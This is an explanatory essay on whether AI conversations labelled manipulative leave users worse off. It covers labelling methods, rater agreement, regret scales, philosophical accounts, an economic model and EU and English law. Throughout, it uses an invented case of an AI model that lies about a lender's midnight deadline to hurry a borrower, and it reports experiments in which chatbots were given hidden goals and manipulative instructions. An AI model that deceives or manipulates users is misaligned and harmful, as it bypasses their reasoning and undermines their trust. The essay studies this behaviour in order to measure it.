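# Do conversations labelled manipulative lead to worse outcomes? Regret, decision quality and belief accuracy after AI advice

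## What a manipulation label claims and which outcomes could test it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now advise people on ordinary decisions about money, work, health and relationships. A chatbot can push a user towards a choice by means that have little to do with the merits of that choice, and researchers have developed several ways to identify conversations where this happens. Each method produces a manipulation label, which is a judgement that a conversation or message was manipulative. The judgement can come from a human, a classifier or the design of an experiment.

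A manipulation label describes how the adviser influenced the person, who may or may not end up with a false belief, a poor choice or a lasting regret. Many studies that produce such labels examine only the text of the conversation. Those that also follow the person afterwards mostly measure whether the person changed their mind, and very few measure whether the person ended up worse off.

In an invented case, a borrower with a variable-rate mortgage asks an AI assistant whether to switch to a fixed rate. The assistant recommends switching and says the lender will withdraw the offer at midnight, a deadline it made up to push her towards the fixed rate. She switches that evening. Over the following year market rates rise, and the fixed rate saves her money.

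### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Three other kinds of influence lie close to it.

- Rational persuasion offers honest evidence and arguments that the person can examine and reject, as the assistant would have done by setting out the cost of each loan under several paths for interest rates.
- Deception deliberately causes a false belief, such as the belief that the offer ends at midnight.
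- Coercion removes acceptable options until one is left, as a lender would by threatening to call in the loan unless the borrower fixed.

Deception is a special case of manipulation, according to both *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023). Manipulation can also rely only on true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

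It is less clear whether manipulation has to be covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and Carroll and colleagues think some such covertness is probably a prerequisite. On their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) cites guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which most people call manipulative even though the target usually notices them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, says more cautiously that manipulation "often operates covertly".

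Two careful raters can apply different definitions of manipulation to the same guilt-tripping message and disagree without either making a mistake. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's view that influences run along a continuum, with no sharp line between manipulative and non-manipulative. If he is right, any yes-or-no label relies on a cutoff that the concept of manipulation does not set.

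### Who or what applies the label

Manipulation labels come from the condition an experimenter assigned, from human raters, or from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate transcripts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used all three in one experiment. Its 1,035 participants each picked an everyday question and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the assistant. Four versions had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and the other two had neither.

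With a label by assignment, later differences between the groups can be interpreted causally, because chance decides who gets the manipulative adviser. But the label records the model's instructions, and a model may follow them weakly or manipulate without them. The label can also cover more than the word "manipulative" suggests. In two of Shen and colleagues' four manipulative versions, the hidden goal was prosocial, meaning the assistant was steering people towards something meant to be good for them.

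Human raters look at what the model wrote. Two trained annotators rated 17 of these conversations, and Shen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.80 for whether the assistant pursued a hidden incentive and 0.61 for how manipulative the conversation was. Ratings from an LLM judge with the same instructions correlated with the human ratings at 0.57. The participants also rated how manipulative their partner had been, but people can't easily report an influence that worked because they didn't notice it.

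Agreement elsewhere is no better, and often worse:

- In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged whether dialogues contained mental manipulation, and a majority vote settled each label. Their agreement, on a similar scale from chance to perfect, was 0.429. They found accusation, denial and feigned innocence hard to call.
- In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns conversations between AI agents, pairs of human annotators gave the same answer to yes-or-no questions about a transcript 68% of the time (0.27 after correction for chance). They agreed with each other less often than either agreed with the automated scorer.
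- In *CogManip* (2026), human and LLM-judge scores for 1,680 dialogues correlated at 0.459, after the researchers had rescaled the scores because some annotators used a range from 0 to 120 while the judge mostly stayed between 20 and 40.

The *CogManip* paper cites a correlation of 0.459, with a very small p-value, as strong evidence that its judge is reliable. The p-value shows only that the correlation is not zero. A correlation of 0.459 means that one set of scores accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The labels can also change with the choice of judge. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, changing the labelling model altered three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the amount of conversation it could see. Those labels described chatbot actions such as validating or probing, so the result applies to manipulation only by analogy.

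Raters and judges who see only the transcript also can't always tell when a claim is false. In the mortgage case, the transcript contains an urgent deadline but nothing to show that the lender never set one. A rater needs the lender's terms or the assistant's instructions to know that the urgency is false. Without them, the message looks like a helpful reminder.

### One message or a whole conversation

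Some labels apply to single messages. Akbulut and colleagues had an LLM judge check each of the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, which are tactics a reader can identify in a message. The cues include appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, and false urgency, which fits the invented deadline.

A person makes only one final choice per conversation, so comparing cues with outcomes requires combining the message labels into one label per conversation. Akbulut and colleagues label a conversation by whether it contains at least one cue. This rule is reasonable, but it makes longer conversations more likely to be labelled even when cues are no more frequent in them. If one reply in ten contains a cue, and cues fall at random, a conversation with five replies has a 41% chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with twenty replies has an 88% chance. People who stay for long conversations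 may also differ from others in how they decide.

Scorers can also disagree about which part of a conversation counts. One question in *Inter-Agent Influence* was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automated scorer counted offers made at any point, while the human annotators counted only those made before the other agent rejected the proposal.

Rating a conversation as a whole avoids adding up ratings of single messages, and it can catch steering that no single message reveals, such as ten accurate replies that all favour the fixed rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million whole conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This is broader than manipulation, since a user can hand over a decision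 without being pushed.

When raters judge a whole conversation, they also read the user's messages. If the borrower types "I've signed and I feel sick about it", that line may raise the manipulation rating. A later finding that conversations rated more manipulative contain more regret would then be partly circular.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by influencing someone in a way that undermines their reasoning, whatever the result. By their definition, every case of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs when the manipulation changes what the person believes or does, and the change goes against the person's interests. The borrower suffered process harm when the assistant invented the deadline. The influence also succeeded if the deadline made her sign, but it is harder to determine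 whether signing went against her interests.

Both harms are hard to observe, so the DeepMind team measures proxies for them. For process harm, they count how often the model uses manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they record whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed, compared with people who read static information cards. This second measure covers only the first of the two conditions, because it counts a change towards a better choice the same as a change towards a worse one. The researchers call it "persuasive efficacy" because honest persuasion may have produced some of the change, and they note that research ethics rules out inflicting real harm on participants.

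A link between manipulation cues and outcomes would be useful because developers can count cues before releasing a model, whereas harm to users appears only later and may go unnoticed. Akbulut and colleagues observe that if cues strongly predicted outcomes, cue counts could serve as an early warning. The link also matters legally because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A label that describes only process is therefore not enough to determine whether a system broke the rule.

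### Four outcomes and one mortgage

Four outcomes could show whether a person ended up worse off. Decision regret is a person's later report that they wish they had chosen differently. Decision quality is how good the choice was given the person's goals and the information available at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Belief accuracy is how close a belief is to the truth, or to the probability that the available evidence supports. Reversal on reflection occurs when a person changes their choice after time passes, they get fuller information or they are told how someone influenced them.

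Sharma and colleagues' framework relates to several of these outcomes. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They chose these three criteria because each can lead to actions that the person later regrets. However, the outcomes may not agree with one another, as in the borrower's conversation.

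| Outcome | What one would have to find out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decision regret | Whether, a year later, she wishes she had kept the variable rate | No harm: she is glad she fixed |
| Belief accuracy | What she believed that evening, compared with the lender's real terms | Harm: she believed in a deadline that did not exist |
| Decision quality | Her goals, her finances and the rates on offer that evening | Undecided: the saving cannot settle it |
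| Reversal on reflection | What she would choose after learning that the assistant made up the deadline | Depends on when she learns it |

The later rise in rates does not settle decision quality, because she did not know about it when she chose. If she could not have afforded higher payments, fixing was probably sound, with or without the deadline. If she planned to sell the house within months and would owe a charge for leaving the fixed loan early, it was probably a poor choice that happened to turn out well. Whether she reverses the decision could depend on when she discovers the trick. The next morning, she might well cancel and compare other lenders. A year later, with the savings in her account, she might be angry at the assistant but keep the loan.

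This conversation would count as harmless manipulation if a study measured only regret, but as harmful if it checked only whether her belief about the deadline was accurate.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Existing experiments most often test whether the label predicts that people are influenced. They usually measure belief shift, which is how much a person's stated belief changes between the start and end of a conversation. Labels don't necessarily predict this shift. When Shen and colleagues ran four existing detection methods over their conversations, the scores had little or no relation to the size of the shift.

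Belief shift cannot show whether the label predicts that people end up worse off. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate, among other statements, that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. If someone moves twenty points towards agreeing, there is no agreed true value to score the move against. "Worse off" also needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. They point out that comparing people with their own earlier state is not enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. For the borrower, one could compare her outcome with what would have happened if she had never asked the assistant, or if it had answered honestly. If an honest answer would have led her to fix her loan at the same rate the following week, the invented deadline made almost no difference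 to her finances.

The remaining question is whether being worse off is part of what manipulation means. Some definitions include harm of this kind. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who says manipulation makes a person's beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of the standard they should meet, in ways "typically not in her self-interest". Because of the word "typically", this definition can still cover a lucky borrower. If the definition required actual harm, the borrower's conversation would stop counting as manipulative once rates rose, even though the transcript was the same. The second question would also become trivial, because every conversation labelled manipulative would be harmful by definition. People can use a label to predict an outcome only if they can apply it before they know the outcome, which is a practical reason to leave harm out of the definition.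 *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) gives a moral reason too, that a good goal does not remove the problem if the process "bypasses reasoning or consent".

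## Why a good outcome does not rule out manipulation

The borrower in the mortgage example got a cheaper loan, but the assistant lied to her about the deadline. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation count the lie as manipulation regardless of what the loan cost. Some economists and one article of EU law, however, make harm part of the test.

### Manipulation for the target's own good

In Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a stubborn heart patient refuses a medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. His nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?", and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill classes this as manipulation, even though taking the medicine is in the patient's best interests.

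The case led Barnhill to reject a definition she had been considering. She started from Robert Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions*, which holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief should be true and relevant, and an emotion should fit the situation. Barnhill found this too broad. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and the president acts out of excessive self-interest. The president falls short of an ideal, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice. Requiring that the target fail to act in their own best interests would exclude this case, but it would also exclude the heart patient. She therefore required only that falling short of the ideal typically goes against the target's interests,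 as in the definition quoted earlier, or is likely to in the particular context.

*Interpersonal Manipulation*, a later paper, attributes to Barnhill the view that manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest. Her draft doesn't support that reading. Her condition concerns the kind of lapse, not how a particular lapse turns out, so it can cover a borrower who gets lucky. However, Barnhill treats plain lying as a separate kind of influence, so on her account the invented deadline would count as manipulation because of the panic it causes, if it counts at all. Noggle includes lies in manipulation, as do Akbulut and colleagues.

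Whether beneficial manipulation is wrong is a separate question. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, manipulating people for their own good could never be even slightly wrong. Most people find that implausible. In the entry's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well be right to do so, all things considered, but it would have been better to find an honest way. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that something counts against it even if other considerations outweigh it.

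To make the mortgage example more like Tonya's, suppose the assistant has instructions to keep borrowers out of arrears and calculates that this borrower could not afford her payments if rates rose by two percentage points. It invents the deadline to get her to fix her rate. Its purpose and the result are now both good. But while Irving may have run out of honest options, the assistant had her income and the lender's rates and could simply have shown her the calculation.

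Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It can cost people money, but in their view the deeper harm is to autonomy, which is a reason to prefer the honest route. The encyclopedia reports a related argument about paternalism by the philosopher Massimo Renzo. He argues that someone who manipulates you towards a goal you already have is still not treating you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. In the borrower's case, the assistant took over the decision about when to stop looking at other loans.

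Other philosophers dispute the link to autonomy. Sarah Buss, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choice and so does not remove their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. If that is correct, a manipulation label is not enough to establish that someone lost autonomy, just as it is not enough to establish that they lost money. Researchers would have to measure autonomy separately, like the four outcomes in the previous section.

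Cohen (2025) is more favourable to manipulation than any of these writers. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* he argues that it is often morally bad but not inherently so, and that it works as a "lubricant" for social friction. He would count it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. He therefore accepts that manipulation can turn out well.

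Cohen gives outcomes a small role in deciding what counts as manipulation. The encyclopedia lists unwanted effects on the target among the features that move an influence towards the manipulative end of his continuum. On that view, if two borrowers had identical conversations and one lost money while the other saved money, the first conversation would presumably be a slightly clearer case of manipulation.

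### The same trick with different luck

Suppose market rates fall after the borrower signs, so she pays more than she would have on the variable rate and wishes she had waited. Under a definition that required actual harm, the conversation would now count as manipulative, even though every word of it is the same.

Philosophers call cases like this moral luck. In Thomas Nagel's example, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. People blame him much less if nobody is there than if he kills a pedestrian, although he drove in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in blame is fair, but the driver was drunk in both cases. People might likewise blame the assistant less when the borrower saves money, and still agree that it manipulated her.

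Luck often averages out over many conversations. If an assistant used false deadlines to hurry a thousand people into a thousand unrelated decisions, the lucky and unlucky results would roughly cancel, and the average result would give some evidence about the advice. Luck averages out poorly across mortgages because interest rates change for everyone at once. Researchers who followed a thousand hurried borrowers might find nearly all of them pleased after a year of rising rates, but could find nearly all of them displeased after a year of falling rates.

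Beneficial manipulation is a more serious difficulty than luck for anyone who wants to define manipulation by its results. One could deal with luck by judging influence on its expected outcome, estimated from what was knowable at the time. Hurrying people into long loans before they have compared lenders has a bad expected outcome, even if some of them end up with a good loan. This does not resolve the case of the heart patient, because the medicine works and the nurse had every reason to expect that it would help him.

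### When the influence produces the approval

A year later the borrower says she is glad she fixed her rate. Her approval may be evidence that no harm was done, but she could also come to approve of a poor or manipulated choice in several ways.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get without the person noticing. For example, a borrower who would owe a large charge for leaving her fixed loan may come to feel that she wanted predictable payments all along, mainly because the alternative is out of reach. This could happen after honest advice too, so her satisfaction is weak evidence for or against manipulation by the assistant.

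A manipulator can also directly influence whether the user approves of her choice. Suppose the assistant spends the following months telling her that careful people fix and gamblers don't. By the end of the year she approves of her choice, but she is judging it by a standard the assistant supplied. Even this may not be necessary, because a user who still believes the false claim has no reason to regret acting on it.

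Writers on paternalism discussed this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin suggests that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the restrictions as wise, which he calls future-oriented consent. This justification is fairly convincing for children, because their judgement usually improves as they grow up, for reasons that have little to do with any particular rule.

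In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gives a case where later acceptance doesn't justify changing someone's beliefs. Two adults hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes. Both would then sincerely accept their new beliefs, but Rawls thinks it would still be wrong to put them through the process. If later approval were enough, manipulation would be easiest to justify when it most thoroughly changed the standards people use to judge it.

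Elizabeth Harman's 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning shows that approval can be misleading even when nobody's standards have changed for the worse. She examines the inference from "if I do this, I'll be glad I did" to "I should do this". In one case, taken from Derek Parfit, a teenage girl is deciding whether to have a child now or wait until she can give a child a better start in life. If she has the child now, she will reasonably be glad she didn't wait, because she will love that particular child. But her gladness does not show that having a child now was the better choice, since it comes from an attachment she did not have when she had to choose.

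Similarly, suppose the borrower had been planning to sell, but the charge for leaving the fixed loan kept her in the house for three more years, during which she met her partner, who lives next door. She would not undo any of it, and she is not confused or deceiving herself. Yet fixing the rate may have been a poor decision for someone who was about to move.

It would help to ask the borrower about the loan and the lie separately. Her answer to "Are you glad you fixed the rate?" would reflect how things have gone for her since. To learn what she thinks of the influence itself, an interviewer could ask "Do you mind that the assistant made up the deadline?", but she can only answer that once she knows it was made up.

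### Honest advice can end in loss

In an honest version of the same conversation, the assistant sets out what each loan would cost if rates rose, stayed flat or fell, and correctly says that the offer is open for two more weeks. The borrower thinks about it for several days and chooses the fixed rate. Rates then fall, and she pays more than she needed to and regrets the decision, even though the assistant did not manipulate her.

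Feeling bad after a conversation is weak evidence of manipulation too. Barnhill compares two cases in which a father makes his daughter Janice feel very guilty. In the first, he thinks her holiday in Brazil is a waste of money, and gets her to cancel it by going on about how sick with fear her parents will be. In the second, he has found out that she embezzled money from her employer, and repeatedly tells her that it was wrong and that she should return the money. Barnhill calls only the first case manipulative, because the father knows that the guilt he is causing is excessive, whereas in the second he believes it is appropriate.

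People who infer manipulation from poor choices also risk imposing their own idea of a good choice. The encyclopedia describes a dispute over *Phishing for Phools*, a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller about sales and marketing practices they consider manipulative. Sarah Skwire objects that they see manipulation wherever consumers' choices seem too irrational to explain otherwise, and that this shows contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they are. A researcher who would never pay extra for a fixed interest rate could make the same mistake about a borrower who values certainty more.

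The table gives a mortgage case for each combination of influence and outcome.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | The assistant invents a deadline and she fixes that evening. Rates rise and she saves money. | The assistant invents the same deadline and she fixes that evening. Rates fall and she overpays. |
| **Not manipulative** | The assistant compares the loans honestly and she fixes after a week. Rates rise and she saves money. | The assistant compares the loans honestly and she fixes after a week. Rates fall, she overpays and she regrets it. |

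All four cases are possible, but they need not be equally common. In an invented example, 60 of 100 hurried borrowers end up with an unsuitable loan, compared with 40 of 100 who received an honest comparison. The manipulation label would then predict worse loans, even though 40 hurried borrowers did fine. The philosophical arguments show only that manipulation and bad outcomes can each occur without the other, so data are needed to find out how often they do.

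### An economic model that makes harm part of the definition

There is a reasonable case for caring mainly about results. People usually ask for advice because they want a good loan or a correct diagnosis, and a regulator with limited staff may sensibly focus on practices that leave people worse off. A definition of manipulation based on ideals for belief and emotion also requires someone to decide what those ideals are. And many users would be happy for a website to steer them towards better products without their noticing.

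In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) note that changing someone's behaviour may be good for that person, and they use the term "behavioral manipulation" only when the change does harm. They use a mathematical model to study when online platforms that know more than their users will help or hurt those users.

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets a price. Each product has either high quality, worth 1 to the user, or low quality, worth 0. The user can't see the quality but learns about it from experience, because low-quality products eventually produce bad news, at a rate γ. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a time. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts a long time when ρ is small. A mortgage with a low introductory interest rate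 and a high rate afterwards would be glossy.

The platform always charges what the user thinks the product is worth. If she believes there is a 50% chance of high quality, she pays 0.5. Without AI, the platform knows no more than she does, and it offers the product she rates highest until bad news arrives. With AI, the platform can tell from data on similar users which products start out glossy. The user doesn't realise that the platform knows this, so she learns nothing from its choice of product. The model's users are otherwise fully rational.

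An example with invented numbers shows why the platform's knowledge can work in either direction. Of 100 loans, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad but not glossy.

- If the platform can't tell them apart, the borrower pays 0.5 for a loan that is worth 0.5 on average, and at the start she breaks even.
- If the platform steers her away from the glossy loans, she gets one of the other 75, of which 50 are good. She pays 0.5 for an average value of about 0.67.
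- If the platform steers her towards a glossy loan, she pays 0.5 for something worth nothing.

The borrower with the glossy loan does worse as time passes. Because she hears no bad news, she gradually rules out the 25 bad loans that have no gloss, but she can't rule out the glossy ones. If the gloss never wears off, her estimate rises from 0.5 towards 0.67, and the platform raises the price to match.

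Whether the platform steers users towards glossy products or away from them depends on how long the gloss lasts. The platform knows that every glossy product is bad and that users will find out once the gloss wears off. If it wears off quickly, the platform earns more by offering something else. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ, the rate at which the gloss wears off, is large enough, both the platform and its users are better off on average with AI than without it. They also prove that when ρ is small enough, AI raises the platform's profits but leaves users worse off on average, because the platform can keep selling a glossy product at a rising price for a long time.

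They also find that adding another product lowers the user's expected welfare when gloss lasts, she has no strong initial view about which products are better, and the platform already has enough products. This is because each added product gives the platform another chance of finding a glossy one to sell her.

The model handles luck well because it compares average results, calculated before anyone knows which products a particular user will see. One lucky customer therefore does not make a harmful practice acceptable. The model also explains when harm is likely, which definitions based on process are not meant to do.

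But whether ρ is large or small, the platform has the same secret advantage over the user and uses it to increase its profits. The authors call the result helpful when the gloss is short-lived and manipulative when it lasts. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could reasonably suspect it in both cases.

The model also leaves out most of what happened to the borrower. The platform only chooses which product to offer and at what price, so it never makes a false claim or puts anyone under time pressure. The user's welfare is the quality of the product minus the price, so a lie doesn't reduce her welfare unless it leads to a worse purchase. The heart patient's nurse could not do anything wrong in such a model. The model was built to study a different problem, so its results can't count against the view that beneficial manipulation exists.

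Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model, which has only one platform and assumes that every user is equally naive. In a footnote, they consider fully rational users, who might treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation. The platform could not then use its extra information, so those users would escape the harm but also lose the helpful steering. Acemoglu and colleagues also call for new empirical research to establish whether platforms behave as the model describes and how much it matters.

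### What the law requires

Courts and legislators have reached different answers on whether a person must suffer harm before the law protects them from manipulation.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. As mentioned earlier, the decision must also cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

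Because of the words "reasonably likely", a lucky result doesn't automatically clear the system. A regulator could accept that this borrower saved money and still argue that giving mortgage borrowers false deadlines is likely to cause serious financial harm. That argument would be harder to make against an assistant that lied only to borrowers who would clearly benefit from fixing their rate.

In English law, a claimant who proves actual undue influence, meaning that someone exerted improper pressure on them, does not also have to prove that the transaction was bad for them. The House of Lords decided this in 1993 in *CIBC Mortgages Plc v Pitt and Another*. Mrs Pitt was resisting a lender's attempt to take possession of her home, and argued that she had signed the mortgage only because of her husband's misrepresentations and undue influence. The Lords rejected the requirement, set by earlier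 Court of Appeal decisions, that people in her position prove the transaction was manifestly disadvantageous to them.

According to LawTeacher's *CIBC Mortgages Plc v Pitt*, the court accepted that Mrs Pitt's husband had exerted undue influence, but she still lost. The lender could enforce the mortgage because he was not its agent and there was no evidence that it knew anything was wrong. Our borrower might face the same problem, because the assistant, not the lender, invented the deadline. It is also unclear whether an English court would treat a chatbot's false deadline as undue influence, since misrepresentation looks like the more natural claim.

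The terms of the bargain still matter in English cases of presumed undue influence, where the claimant has no direct proof of pressure. She can instead show that she trusted the other person and that ordinary motives do not easily explain the transaction. A very bad bargain helps her case because it suggests that something improper happened. Researchers could similarly treat a bad outcome as a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but not as proof of manipulation.

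The two rules also have different purposes. The AI Act prohibits systems and exposes companies to large fines, so legislators have good reason to reserve the ban for serious cases. Undue influence lets a person undo a single transaction that she did not freely enter. The harm requirement in Article 5 is therefore not a general definition of manipulation.

### Would the user endorse it on reflection?

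AI developers face the same choice when they write rules for their models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, it is acceptable for users to rely on the model if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it.

The constitution's rules on manipulation are mostly about method. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also focus on method. They prohibit the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and give psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as examples of steering.

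Reflective endorsement is a more demanding standard than later approval, because it is based on what the user would think under good conditions. Whether it avoids the problem of manufactured approval depends on what those conditions are. The borrower would at least have to know that the deadline was false. She should also answer without knowing which way rates moved, since knowing that she saved money could influence her. And if the assistant has spent months teaching her to despise variable rates, we can't rely on her current opinions either.

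One solution would be to use the values she had before the conversation. This deals with Rawls's forced conversions and with the attachments in Harman's argument, which form only after the choice. But it gives the wrong answer when honest advice changes someone's mind. Suppose the assistant shows the borrower accurate figures, and she realises for the first time how much she dislikes financial risk. She now endorses fixing by a standard she did not have before the conversation, yet the assistant did nothing wrong.

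We can accept this change and reject the one that came from months of talk about gamblers only by looking at how each came about. Reflective endorsement therefore can't replace an account of which influences are manipulative, because we need that account to decide whose endorsement to trust.

The standard is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can observe what a user would say under these conditions. A developer can observe ratings at the end of a conversation, or answers to a survey some weeks later. If it trains a model to raise those scores, the model could learn to win approval by any means that works, including those the standard is supposed to exclude.

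A person can sometimes endorse a tactic in advance. The borrower might tell the assistant that she always puts off financial decisions, and ask it to nag her every day until she has chosen a loan. Nagging is on the encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics, and an LLM judge that saw only the later messages might well flag them. But she agreed to the pressure before it could affect her judgement. Her request does not cover an invented deadline, unless she asked for that too.

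## How the outcomes are measured and how a label is tested against them

Researchers can record the borrower's questionnaire answers, the loan she picked, what she does when offered the choice again, and how likely she thinks various events are, but they can't observe what she would think under ideal conditions. Each of these measures can mislead, and even a good measure of harm will show little if the manipulation labels are often wrong.

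### Regret

Medical researchers often measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. Respondents think back to one particular decision and rate their agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). In paraphrase, the statements are:

- It was the right decision.
- I regret the choice.
- I would choose the same again.
- The choice did me a lot of harm.
- The decision was wise.

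*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* explains how researchers score the answers. They subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25. They then reverse the scores for the statements about regret and harm, because agreeing with those means more regret, and average all five scores. The result runs from 0 (no regret) to 100.

Suppose the borrower agrees that fixing was right and wise (25 points each) and is neutral about doing it again (50). She disagrees that she regrets it (75, reversed to 25) and strongly disagrees that it harmed her (100, reversed to 0). Her points add up to 125, which is divided by five to give a score of 25. The scoring instructions in the PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a free version of the questionnaire, leave out the reversal and the division. Following them literally would give a person with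 no regret a score of 200.

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested the questionnaire on four groups of patients facing different decisions. Answers to the five statements were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.81 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect consistency). Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of -0.40 to -0.60) and had felt more conflicted about it.

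There is less evidence from outside medicine. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave an Italian version of the scale to 2,534 university students, who imagined everyday choices such as whether to watch a film or clean the house. The statements still formed a single measure, but the students did not face the consequences of a real decision, so it is hard to know how well the scale would work for a decision such as taking out a mortgage.

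Most people report little regret. In *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (2016), a review of 59 studies, the mean score was 16.5. Some researchers therefore turn the score into a yes or no, and the regret rate they report depends heavily on the cutoff they choose. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy* (Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 419 men a year after prostate surgery and counted a score of 10 or more as high regret. A man reaches 10 if he agrees, rather than strongly agrees, that his decision was right and that it was wise, even if he gives the most favourable answer to everything else. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis* counted patients as having regret only if they agreed with the statement "I regret the choice that was made".

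The PhenX Toolkit recommends giving the survey when people can reflect on the effects of a decision, and only for a discrete decision. It therefore suits a choice like taking out a mortgage, but not a gradual change, such as when someone stops seeing her friends over months of talking to a companion chatbot.

Regret can also grow or fade. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* cites a long-term study of prostate cancer in which regret became more common over time among men who had radiotherapy, and less common among men whose doctors only monitored the cancer. Diotaiuti and colleagues cite research in which people more often recalled regretting things they had done when looking back over a short period, and things they had failed to do when looking back over a longer one. If this applies to financial advice, a survey after a week would be better able to detect an assistant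 that rushes people into loans, while a survey after a year would be better able to detect one that talks people out of them.

### How outcomes colour regret

After a year, the borrower also knows what happened to interest rates. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review about women with cancer making fertility decisions, describes two sources of regret. People may blame themselves for deciding badly, or they may learn that another option would have been better. The Decision Regret Scale combines the two, since the words "right" and "wise" prompt people to judge the decision, while the statement about harm concerns its results.

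In Hirtsiefer and colleagues' study, men with severe urinary symptoms or poor sexual function after surgery had more than twice the odds of high regret. (The abstract and the results table give different figures, but both are above two.) These men could not have known beforehand how their surgery would turn out. They also reported their symptoms and regret in the same set of questionnaires, so low mood could have worsened both.

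Asking people to judge only the decision may not avoid this problem, because people find this difficult, as Baron and Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one experiment, 40 people rated the quality of thinking behind a series of gambles on a scale from -30 to 30. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his thinking 7.5 on average when he won and -6.5 when he lost. They knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that he had no information they lacked, so they had no reason to rate his thinking lower when he lost.

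Learning what the rejected option would have paid had a similar effect. When the man took the safe $200, his rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. A borrower with a fixed rate gets the same kind of information when she reads what other people are paying on variable rates.

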